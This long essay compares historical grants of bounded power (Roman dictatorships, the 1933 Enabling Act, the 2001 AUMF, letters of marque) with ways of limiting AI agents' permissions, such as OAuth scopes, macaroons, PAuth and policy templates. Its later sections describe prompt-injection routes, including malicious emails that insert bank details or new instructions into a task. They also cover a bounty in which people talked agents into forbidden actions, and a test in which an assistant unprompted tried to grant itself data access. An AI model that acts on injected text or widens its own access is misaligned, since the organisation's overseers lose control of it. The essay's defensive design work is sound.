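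Julius Caesar lengthened his own grant of power in stages. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days and held elections. He took the office again the next year, then for ten years in 46 BC, and for life in early 44 BC. No Roman official could then lawfully remove him, and a group of senators killed him on 15 March.

The earlier dictators had stricter limits than Sulla and Caesar, but they also had less military force behind them. Their soldiers were mostly citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers expected land and money from their general and would fight other Romans for him, so a six-month limit would probably not have stopped either man.

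### The Enabling Act of 1933

Germany's Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag passed the act on 23 March 1933 by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. The police had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote.

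The act had several limits, and all of them failed:

- The Reichstag had to survive as an institution. It did, but in July 1933 the cabinet banned every party except the Nazi Party, so nobody was left in it to object.
- The Reichsrat, which represented the German states, had to survive too. The cabinet abolished it in February 1934.
- The president's powers had to stay intact. In August 1934, as President Hindenburg was dying, the cabinet merged his office with Hitler's.
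- The act would lapse if another government replaced the existing one. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the Nazis' coalition partner, left the cabinet in June 1933. Lawyers could have argued that this ended the act, but no independent body would have upheld the argument.
- The act would expire on 1 April 1937. The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The Allies repealed it in September 1945.

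The cabinet did have some legal cover for the changes of 1934. In January of that year, the one-party Reichstag had unanimously given it the power to make new constitutional law. By then the Reichstag, which was supposed to limit the cabinet's powers, was approving whatever the cabinet wanted.

Similar limits had worked ten years earlier. In October 1923, during the hyperinflation, the Reichstag passed an enabling act for Gustav Stresemann's cabinet that was to lapse by 31 March 1924, or sooner if the coalition changed. The cabinet used it to set up the bank that issued a new, stable currency. The act lapsed in November, when the Social Democrats left the coalition. A second act that December, also justified by the distress of people and Reich, expired on schedule in February 1924. The Reichstag of 1923 still had rival parties that could bring down a cabinet, which explains the different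 outcome far better than the drafting of the acts does.

### The 2001 authorisation

On 12 September 2001, the White House sent Congress a draft that would have let the president use force against those responsible for the previous day's attacks and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), leading members strongly opposed the second power and removed it, because it would have let the president attack any terrorist or potential aggressor in the world, indefinitely.

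Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) lets the president use force against the nations, organisations and persons that "he determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured those who did. The force must be meant to prevent more terrorism by those same parties. The Senate passed it 98–0 and the House 420–1. The House rejected a motion to make the president report every 60 days.

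Congress had therefore considered an open-ended grant and chosen a purpose-specific one. But the grant it chose had no end date, named no organisations, and let the president decide who was responsible.

The Bush administration later cited the act as authority for electronic surveillance of suspected terrorists without the approval of the special court that normally authorises it. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate's Democrats in 2001, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration had tried to add the words "in the United States" to the power to use force, and that he refused. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official record of the debate doesn't mention this.

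Barack Obama's administration extended the act to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda. Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* points out that the act doesn't contain that phrase. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflicts, reports that the administration applied the act to al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, in Yemen, and al-Shabaab, in Somalia. Both groups emerged years after the attacks. Obama's lawyers also argued that the act covered the Islamic State (ISIS), although ISIS had split from al-Qaeda.

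There was a serious argument for applying the law to ISIS. The group grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which the United States had been fighting for years, and it would be odd if the law stopped covering an enemy because it broke with its allies. The executive branch's *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* for 2019 listed al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS, al-Shabaab and several al-Qaeda branches as covered. According to the report, the United States used force that year against every group on the list except al-Qaeda's North African branch.

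*Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) cites a 2021 Brown University study that found presidents had acted under the 2001 authorisation in at least 22 countries. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) reports later strikes under the authorisation on two ISIS sites in north-western Nigeria, carried out on 25 December 2025 with the Nigerian government's consent. In an interview reported in Reason's *Scrap It and Start All Over* (2026), Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel in 2001, said he was surprised that anyone still relied on the authorisation and had never expected it to outlast the threat of that year.

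Lawyers disagree about whether Congress lost control of the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) or quietly consented to its growth. *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that successive administrations stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation. *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* (Vladeck, 2024) describes a drift of war powers to the president in which Congress acquiesced by leaving the text alone. *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026) argues that Congress approved and managed the campaign by other means. Congress knew about the wars fought under the AUMF and kept funding them, which is some evidence of consent. But a member who votes to fund troops already in the field hasn't necessarily agreed to the choice of enemy. A vote on each new enemy would have shown more clearly whether members agreed.

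As of September 2026 the act was still in force, and a repeal bill from December 2025 had made no progress in the House. Goldsmith thinks the act matters less than it did because the United States now holds few detainees, some of the terrorist threats have faded, and presidents rely more on powers they claim directly from the Constitution.

### Letters of marque

The US Constitution lets Congress license private parties to use force at sea. In June 1812, after declaring war on Britain, Congress set the terms for these licenses. The owners of a private warship had to describe the ship and its crew and post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if it carried more than 150 men. They forfeited the bond if they broke the law or their instructions, or failed to pay for damage they caused. They didn't own a captured ship until a court ruled the capture lawful.

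The court was effective because captors had a financial reason to bring their prizes in for inspection. A ship without a court's ruling was hard to sell, since its former owners might claim it back. By contrast, a Roman dictator who exceeded his task needed nothing from the tribunes.

The system was weaker when a crew robbed a ship at sea and then let it go. During the war, men from the American privateer *Scourge* robbed a Haitian schooner, the *Amiable Nancy*, although Haiti was neutral. In 1818 the US Supreme Court held the privateer's owners liable for the schooner's actual losses, even though they hadn't ordered the robbery, but refused to add punitive damages. Victims of such robberies had to identify the ship and sue in its home country, and many probably never did. The bond was also small compared with the value of a loaded merchant ship.

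It is hard to say how well the limits worked overall, because nobody knows how many wrongful captures never reached a court. They worked well enough for Congress to rely on privateers for much of its naval war. But the main European powers thought privateering did too much harm to trade, and in 1856 they agreed to abolish it.

### Must Congress supply a principle?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts have inferred that Congress can't hand it to someone else. But laws have to leave some decisions to the people who carry them out. The Supreme Court allows this if Congress gives those people an "intelligible principle" to follow.

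The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law let the president raise or lower an import duty by up to half the existing rate to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. After an expert commission investigated, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six. An importer objected that only Congress could set taxes. The Court upheld the increase because Congress had decided the policy, and the president only had to find the difference in costs and apply it.

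In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Court rejected a much looser grant. A Depression-era recovery law let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries but never defined fair competition. Trade associations had often drafted the codes. The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn, had been convicted of breaking the code for their trade. All nine justices ruled for them, and Justice Cardozo called the law "delegation running riot". The law was due to expire within three weeks, though its supporters wanted to extend it.

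The US Supreme Court hasn't used the rule against delegating legislative power to strike down a grant to a president or a federal agency since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge that pays for the fund, and the law requires only that the money be "sufficient" for the services it describes. The challengers wanted the law to set a maximum amount or rate. Justice Kagan, writing for the six-justice majority, replied that a numerical limit could be too high to restrain the agency, while a limit in words could be strict. She read "sufficient" as barring the FCC from raising more than the programme needs. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Congress had let an agency decide the size of a tax.

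Kagan is right that a number isn't always a better limit, but a word such as "sufficient" works as a limit only if someone checks what the programme needs. The company in the earlier example would have the same problem if it told its agent to spend "what is sufficient to keep suppliers happy".

The Court was stricter about tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, at rates he could change at will. In February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the act authorises no tariffs at all. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no president had used it for tariffs in its first half-century. He and two other justices added that Congress must speak clearly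 when it hands over a power of such economic importance. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Congress has to grant the most consequential powers expressly, just as a power of attorney has to expressly authorize gifts. The 1922 tariff law did so, and also set a formula and a cap.

The ruling came about a year after the first of these tariffs, and by then importers had paid well over $100 billion. Trump then turned to a 1974 trade law that still let him impose tariffs, but only up to 15% and for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

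The broad constitutional rule against delegation has restrained American presidents very little since 1935. Courts have restrained them more by reading particular grants of power narrowly, but are less likely to do so in foreign affairs, where the Supreme Court has long accepted wider delegation. *Authorization and Delegation* (Beach, 2021) applies the revived debate over delegation to authorisations of military force.

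### Why lawmakers delegate to experts

Lawmakers can know what they want without knowing how to get it, and the facts may change faster than they can amend a law. In 1970, for example, Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency control or ban fuel additives whose emissions endangered public health. The law set no limit for lead in petrol, and scientists disagreed about how much lead was dangerous.

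The agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. Manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rules by five votes to four after examining the evidence. The agency tightened the limit as the evidence grew stronger, and in 1985 it ordered a cut from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 by the start of 1986. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Some of the fall came from other changes, such as the end of lead solder in food cans, but the phase-out is widely considered one of the great successes of public-health regulation.

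If Congress had set the lead limit itself in 1970, the limit would probably have been too lenient, and Congress would have had to fight the lead industry again each time it wanted to lower it. The agency had wide discretion over how much lead to allow, but only for a named purpose. It also had to publish its reasons and defend them in court, and Congress controlled its budget. These constraints don't guarantee good decisions, since an agency can misread evidence or grow too close to the industry it regulates, but they allowed people outside the agency to see its mistakes and challenge them.

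### How broad powers grow

A grant can grow through a series of plausible interpretations. The 2001 act covered the organisation behind the attacks. Government lawyers added groups that had joined the fight alongside it, and then a group that had once belonged to it. When each new reading adds groups closely connected to one already covered, each step may be small, but the last group can have almost no connection with the first. By the time *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) reviewed the act's first fifteen years, al-Qaeda's senior leaders of 2001 were dead, captured or in hiding, and affiliates had appeared in several countries.

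The use of the 2002 authorisation against Iraq also expanded. Its text concerned the threat from Iraq, but Trump's first administration cited it as part of the justification for killing an Iranian general, Qassim Soleimani, in 2020 (TRT World, *US Senate unanimously endorses repeal of 2002 Iraq invasion authorisation*). Congress repealed it in December 2025, when presidents rarely used it any more.

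Renewal can also become routine. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency. The yearly deadline hasn't ended the emergency because the president holds the powers, also decides whether to renew them, and faces almost no consequences for doing so.

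An end date works differently if someone other than the holder of the power must consent to renewal. Repealing the 2001 act over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the act expired unless Congress renewed it, 51 senators or 218 representatives could end it by voting no. Gonzales wants such an end date, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer under Obama, called it a good idea in principle. Johnson recalled a member of Congress telling him that once Congress has conferred an authority, it is "almost impossible to take it back."

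Sometimes the holder can also obstruct the people who are supposed to revoke the grant. Hitler's cabinet banned the opposition parties, whose legislators could have voted to revoke its powers. American presidents have a milder advantage because they can veto a measure that ends their powers. Congress once wrote laws that let its two chambers vote to end an emergency or withdraw troops without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that such votes lack legal force. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

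In June 2026, both chambers for the first time passed a resolution of the older kind, directing Trump to withdraw US forces from hostilities with Iran. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, he refused and later resumed bombing. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reports that another attempt failed in the Senate soon after the House had passed a measure. A legislature cannot easily revoke a president's powers if it needs the agreement of both chambers and then of the president himself.

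### Remembering the abuses

People remember Caesar and Hitler, who abused broad powers, better than Buteo and Stresemann, who did not, and this makes such powers look more dangerous than they are. Suppose a hundred governments receive emergency powers and five abuse them. If history books describe all five abuses but only five of the ninety-five uneventful cases, a reader will conclude that half of all such grants end in abuse, when the true rate was 5%.

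The historical record can also be biased toward understating abuse. Romans had patriotic reasons to tell stories about dictators who resigned promptly, and governments may keep small abuses secret. Nobody has a complete list of emergency grants from which to calculate a reliable rate of abuse.

It is also hard to tell whether open-ended grants of power caused the abuse that followed. Sulla had already conquered Rome when he was made dictator, and the Nazis were already arresting opponents when the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act. Both would have had enormous power without these grants. A person who intends to abuse power has a strong reason to demand open-ended terms, so such terms would be associated with abuse even if they never caused any.

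These cases therefore can't show how often broad grants go wrong, but they are better evidence of how the failures happen and how severe they can be. A low rate of abuse is little reassurance when a single failure can destroy every other safeguard, as it did in Germany.

### Wording or enforcement?

Specific wording alone restrained very few holders of these powers. The Enabling Act protected the Reichsrat by name, but the cabinet abolished that chamber within a year. In Rome, by contrast, Manlius gave up his war because the tribunes could stop him.

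Independent enforcement has worked for detention under the 2001 act, but hardly at all for drone strikes or decisions about where to fight. As Bomboy recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) that an American held as an enemy combatant must be able to challenge his detention before a neutral decision-maker. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the justices rejected the president's military tribunals, and in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) they upheld the right of Guantánamo detainees to have a court review their detention. A prisoner can sue and a judge can order his release, but the target of a drone strike usually doesn't know about it beforehand. Courts have also avoided deciding where a president may fight.

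In a post excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* (2026), Goldsmith concludes that only politics restrains a president's use of force, and that it rarely does so before a disaster. Congress's control of funding has been one of the stronger political tools, because a president can ignore a resolution more easily than he can pay an army without Congress. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) credits funding conditions with forcing presidents to change their missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993.

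Even without a court ruling, the wording of the 2001 act somewhat limited how the executive used it. In its report for 2019, the executive accepted that committing terrorism isn't enough to bring a group under the act. Presidents also haven't cited the act for their attacks on Iran. The White House report instead cites the president's constitutional powers as the basis for the strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites, so the act's limits didn't prevent them.

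Whoever enforces a limit on power still needs that limit to be clearly worded. The Roman tribunes could point out that the dictator had been appointed only to drive a ritual nail, and a prize court could check whether a ship was British. In *Schechter*, the law was so vague that the judges had no boundary to enforce and had to strike down the whole scheme.

### What applies to software agents

Unlike the Reichstag of 1933, a company can usually take back the powers it has granted, by canceling an AI agent's credentials without the agent's consent. It loses this advantage if the agent also administers the company's user accounts or decides which warnings managers see. The controls for revoking a grant should therefore be in a system that the agent can't change.

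An AI agent's permissions could widen through interpretation, as the 2001 act's did, even if the agent isn't seeking more power. Suppose a company lets its accounts-payable agent pay listed suppliers "and related companies". The agent pays a supplier's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's contractor, then a firm that the contractor recommends. Each payment may seem sensible, and each could serve as a precedent for the next. The company could prevent this by limiting payments to a list that only staff can extend.

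An end date needs similar care. If an agent's grant expires every quarter but a manager can renew it by clicking a reminder, renewal may soon become as much a formality as the yearly renewal of the Iran emergency. Renewal is an actual decision if the manager has to review the agent's payments and remove any power it didn't use. The company also has to plan for the grant lapsing, because a manager who knows that all payments would stop has little choice but to renew it.

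Privateers sailing under letters of marque couldn't sell a captured ship or its cargo with clear title until a court had approved the capture. A company could build a similar check into its agent's work by letting the agent prepare unusual payments freely but having a separate system hold the money until it has matched each payment to an approved invoice. The agent then couldn't complete a payment by avoiding the check. This works because payments can be delayed, but it would not help once an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

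## How can a purpose be turned into an enforceable permission?

A computer can check what an agent is doing much more easily than why. For example, a database query that fetches one employee's salary looks the same whether the agent is running payroll or satisfying a colleague's curiosity. To enforce a purpose, someone has to translate it into limits that software can check, such as limits on actions, resources, amounts and times.

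An enforceable permission rarely matches its purpose exactly. A tighter limit usually blocks more acts that don't serve the purpose, but also more that do.

### Naming the purpose and checking later

European data protection law refers to purposes directly instead of translating them into other terms. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with them. A shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels can't simply sell them to an insurer that wants to price home cover.

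Deciding whether a new use is compatible takes judgement. Article 6 lists factors including the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. The organisation must make this assessment itself and be able to show that it complied. A regulator or court usually checks only afterwards, often because someone has complained. The fine for breaching the basic principles can be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

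The rule covers unforeseen misuses, which no list of permitted queries can do. But the database has answered the query long before a regulator asks about it. A company can use both approaches by putting limits in the software and recording the purpose for whoever later reviews the logs.

### What an OAuth scope leaves out

The supplier in the earlier example, here called Marsh Castings, overcharged the company by $3,000 and then sent an approved invoice for $4,200. The company's agent should pay the difference, $1,200.

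The agent would probably reach the bank through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. The company's finance manager logs in at the bank, which asks whether the agent may make payments. If she agrees, the bank issues the agent an access token to include with each request. The token has a scope, a label such as "payments" for a type of operation. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it.

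The bank checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers payments. The $1,200 payment to Marsh passes these checks, but so would a $40,000 payment to a stranger, unless another control stopped it. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a mismatch between operators and operations. A scope covers the operator (transfer money), but the manager wants to authorise an operation, which also includes the amount and the recipient.

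This matters less for the uses OAuth was designed for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Reading an itinerary involves far fewer details that could go wrong than making a payment does.

Finer scopes don't solve the problem, because the combinations multiply. A bank that wanted a separate scope for each combination of 40 suppliers, ten bands of amounts and twelve months would need 4,800 scopes. None of them could limit a payment to "the invoice less what Marsh owes us", because that amount depends on figures the agent hasn't looked up yet.

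### Approving one payment in detail

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published in 2023, lets an application ask for permission in structured detail. The agent could request permission to pay $1,200 to Marsh's account for invoice 118. The manager would see those details, and the resulting token would cover only that payment.

But the agent has to know the amount before it asks, and the manager has to approve every payment. Sharma and colleagues conclude that for a task with many steps, the extension amounts to confirming each one. This conclusion is too pessimistic for standing permissions, because a bank can define its own fields, such as a list of payees, a maximum amount and an end date. A single approval would then cover many invoices. But it would also let the agent overpay Marsh by $3,000, since $4,200 is under any sensible maximum.

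With token exchange, another extension, the agent swaps the manager's token for one that names both of them, so the bank's log shows the agent acting for the manager. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, points out that neither extension determines what a person may delegate. The organisation must decide that, and the system that receives the request must enforce the decision.

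Vuppala's team was testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Checking that the tester had a valid login would not have revealed that the assistant was exceeding its job.

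### Tokens that can only get narrower

A capability, as Hardy proposed, combines the name of a resource with the permission to use it. Some modern capability tokens also let a holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, do this with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the right key can compute. The bank starts with a secret key k and an identifier for the token, and each restriction, called a caveat, produces a new tag from the previous one:

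- s₀ = MAC(k, identifier)
- s₁ = MAC(s₀, "payee is Marsh Castings")
- s₂ = MAC(s₁, "amount at most $5,000")

Suppose the accounts-payable agent hands the payment to a second agent. It adds the caveat "amount at most $1,200", computes s₃ from s₂, and passes on the list of caveats with s₃ alone. The second agent could narrow the token further by computing s₄. It can't remove the $1,200 limit, because it would need s₂ and can't work backwards from s₃. The bank knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every caveat. If S₀ is the original scope and Cᵢ is the set of acts that caveat i allows, the scope after n caveats is

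Sₙ = S₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

which can only stay the same or shrink.

This protects the company from the second agent but not from the first, which still holds the $5,000 token. As Surapani and colleagues note, a restriction also helps only if the system checking it can interpret it, and the bank doesn't know which invoices the company has approved. Macaroons partly solve this because a caveat can require proof from another service. For example, the bank could refuse to pay until the company's accounting system supplies a signed statement that the payment matches an approved invoice. The bank would then have evidence of the payment's purpose from a source other than the agent.

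Surapani and colleagues also describe a newer type of token that ties authority to particular calls and carries evidence of how each agent in a chain received that authority. They regard these tokens as early proposals that depend on services agreeing on a common vocabulary for restrictions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a model may choose the initial scope, even when cryptography prevents later agents from widening it. If that scope is too wide, every token derived from it may still be too wide after attenuation.

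### A delegation that names the agent

South and colleagues extend OAuth's login system so that a service can tell who delegated what to which agent. The manager first logs in and receives an ordinary identity token. She then registers the agent, which gets a token describing it and, if useful, its limitations. She signs a third token, for the delegation, that refers to both tokens and can state the agent's scope and when the delegation expires.

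The bank could then verify that this agent acts for this manager within these limits. The token could also include a summary of the goal, such as "settle approved supplier invoices", but the bank couldn't test a payment against that summary.

South and colleagues recommend that enforceable limits start with resources, such as files, accounts and web addresses, because software can list and check them reliably. They consider plain-language limits on tasks useful but too ambiguous to rely on alone. Starting with resources works well for keeping an agent out of the payroll system, but it doesn't distinguish paying Marsh's invoice from lending Marsh money.

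South and colleagues also propose that a language model turn a user's instructions into a formal policy for the user to review, though they leave testing of this translation to future work. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the permitted directories and denies access to one called "financials2023". Such a list can go out of date. If the project later gets a folder called "financials2024", the list will not mention it, and the agent's access will depend on whether the system refuses unlisted folders by default.

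### Deriving the permission from the task

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, tries to make the permission match the task. The user submits a task in plain language, which by itself authorises the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. The manager might write, "Pay Marsh Castings' invoice 118 if it is approved, less any credit Marsh owes us." The payment would go through as follows.

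1. The manager signs the text, so the agent can't alter it. The bank and the accounting system each receive a copy.
2. A language model at the bank translates the text into a short program, using a restricted form of the Python programming language. The model sees the task and a list of the available tools, but no emails or web pages.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model, extracts the part of the program that determines the bank's own step. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice. The bank never runs the program and uses the slice only as a description of the request it should expect.
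4. The agent asks the accounting system for the invoice and the credit. The system returns each figure in a signed "envelope", which records the value and how it arose, for example ⟨4,200, total of invoice 118⟩.
5. The agent asks the bank to pay $1,200 and attaches the envelopes. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that the invoice is approved, and computes 4,200 − 3,000. It pays only if the result and the recipient match the request.

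In a simplified form of the paper's notation, the bank's slice would be:

```
let invoice = accounts.getInvoice(118)
let credit  = accounts.getCredit("Marsh Castings")
assert invoice.approved
bank.transfer(OUR_ACCOUNT, invoice.account, invoice.total - credit)
```

A request for $1,201, or for $1,200 to another account, doesn't match the permission, so the bank asks the manager whether she wants that exact payment. She doesn't have to work out the $1,200 herself, and the agent never gets general authority to make payments.

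PAuth relies on the manager reading the task before signing it, the bank's model translating it correctly, and each service supplying accurate data. It would therefore accept a false invoice that someone had entered in the accounting system. PAuth doesn't stop an agent from resending an authorised request from another session, which Sharma and colleagues leave to the bank to prevent. The bank also learns more than usual, because it sees the text of the task and the figures behind the payment, including Marsh's overcharge.

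A bigger limitation for standing permissions is that PAuth authorises one concrete task at a time. The restricted programs contain no loops, so the model has to write out repeated steps one by one. "Pay every approved invoice until 31 March" doesn't fit this form, because nobody knows how many invoices will arrive. The company could have someone sign a new task for each batch, but a standing permission would then save less work.

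### How PAuth did in tests

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They based most of the tasks on AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for attacks on agents. They also made 634 requests that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a payee, using a tool the task didn't need or skipping a condition.

When the tasks stated every necessary detail, PAuth let all 100 through without asking the user and blocked all 634 unauthorised requests. With the original wording, it still blocked all 634 but let only 71 tasks through. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something elsewhere, such as a file, so PAuth asked the user about them. It also asked the user about the requests it blocked, so a careless user could still approve a bad one.

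The results were the same whether the tools ran within a single program or on separate servers. GPT-4.1 did most of the translations, and three other models made no mistakes on the parts of the test they tried. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, though each participating service has to pay for its own translations.

Sharma and colleagues wrote the 634 requests to depart from the tasks in particular ways, so the requests aren't a random sample of what attackers try. If they were, a perfect score would put the true failure rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also rewrote the vague tasks, and they acknowledge that the benchmark favours the system. The tests are good evidence that the checking works once the translation is right, but weaker evidence about the translation of instructions that busy people write.

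Two authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them correct, but the printed examples leave some doubt. In one, a user who has moved house wants to change a rent payment to a new landlord, but the slice matches only a standing order that already goes to the new landlord's account. If the order still went to the old landlord, the slice would match nothing and the bank would have to ask the user an unnecessary question. This may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the system. A more serious error could occur when the same user wants to refund $10 to a friend. The slice picks the first incoming $10 payment it finds, so if two people had each sent $10, it could authorise a refund to the wrong person.

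Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors would be harmless, because PAuth refuses anything that no rule allows and a wrong rule would rarely match an attacker's request. That argument is weaker for a mistake such as the $10 refund, since an honest agent may misread the vague sentence in the same way as the bank's model.

### Predicting permissions from a task description

Noyan also derives permissions from the task in an experiment with an invented company, but his permissions are coarser than PAuth's. His classifier predicts types of access, such as reading a database or sending external email, rather than particular acts. The agent receives a permission only if its department is ever allowed to hold it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination.

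Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the 600 invented tasks and kept the other 100 for testing. He compared it with a simple baseline based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that was given only six examples.

| Classifier | Tasks given a surplus permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
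| Word-frequency baseline | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

These rates are rough, because with 100 test tasks the margin of error on the 21% is about eight percentage points either way. RoBERTa-large granted fewer unneeded permissions than Haiku but also withheld more needed ones. Stricter settings increased the share of tasks denied a needed permission, which reached 27% at the strictest setting.

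Noyan thinks a better classifier would not help much, because the permissions are too coarse. The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the severity-weighted excess. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so a classifier that grants it for a harmless lookup also gives access to the sensitive records. When Noyan simulated replacing the model's decisions about external email with a fixed list, precision improved and the share of tasks denied a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%.

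Every task in the experiment was legitimate, so it did not test how the classifier would perform against an attacker. Training and testing also used the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to them rather than how to interpret an unfamiliar task.

### Who writes the policy?

If a model translates a task into a policy, anyone who can manipulate the model can control the policy. A system that derives permissions from tasks may therefore move the weakness elsewhere instead of removing it. Noyan accepts that his classifier would grant too much if an attacker had tampered with the task description. Suppose an email from a stranger gets the words "and update the supplier's bank details" into the description of an invoice task. The classifier would then grant permission to change bank details, because the text does require it. Surapani and colleagues raise the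 same concern about PAuth, since a manipulated prompt could request a broader slice than the user intended.

PAuth has a partial defence because the bank's model reads only text that the manager has signed, so a malicious email that the agent reads later can't change the policy. An attacker has to succeed before the manager signs, whereas an attacker facing an agent with a general permission can succeed at any point while the agent is working.

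The weakness returns when a task depends on information it doesn't contain. If a task says to email a figure to the third address in a contacts file, PAuth's servers don't treat the file's contents as authorised. The agent may open the file beforehand, add the highlighted address to the task and ask the user to sign the new version. The same could happen if the manager wrote "pay Marsh's latest invoice using the details in its email". An agent that relied on a thief's email would insert the thief's account number, and if the manager signed, PAuth would restrict the payment to that account. The 29 tasks that failed in their original wording suggest that people often leave out such details.

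### Breaking the circle

Having a person confirm the scope prevents the model from writing the policy alone. South and colleagues would have the user review the formal policy, while PAuth has the user approve the task text. In PAuth, one signature can replace several requests for approval, since 44 of the 100 test tasks needed at least three tool calls. Vuppala adds that an agent must not be able to approve its own requests. For risky requests, he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a physical device.

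Confirmation takes attention, and it protects only against errors that the person confirming can recognise. A manager can see that $12,000 is wrong for a $1,200 payment, but she is unlikely to notice that a twenty-digit account number belongs to a thief unless the screen compares it with the number on file.

Pre-approved templates turn a purpose into permissions without relying on a model. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification with 21 sets of rules that people write in advance for operations such as payments, refunds and file access. A company fills in the limits, for example $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. Before each action, software outside the model compares the request with the rules and refuses it if no rule covers it. The median check took 53 milliseconds.

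Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into forbidden actions. Participants succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts got through under a restrictive one. This shows that persuading the model didn't switch off the check, but not that the rules were right, because any action the rules allow counts as authorised, however harmful.

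The refund template shows how hard it is to write a purpose into a permission. It requires a reason code from the company's list, but the agent supplies that code in its own request, so a manipulated agent can enter an acceptable reason for a bad refund.

Templates also fit unusual work badly. A template for paying invoices in full would block the $1,200 payment to Marsh, while one that set only a maximum would allow the $3,000 overpayment. Noyan's forbidden combinations had a similar problem. He derived them from a written company policy, so nobody could change them by tampering with a task. When he removed the classifier and relied on department permissions and these rules, the rules cut the severity-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions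 in a forbidden pair, but were blocked because the department held both. Noyan suggests, but has not tested, blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission.

Formal semantics, which gives every rule an exact mathematical meaning, would allow software to prove that a translation adds nothing to the policy. Zhou and Zhang state the condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

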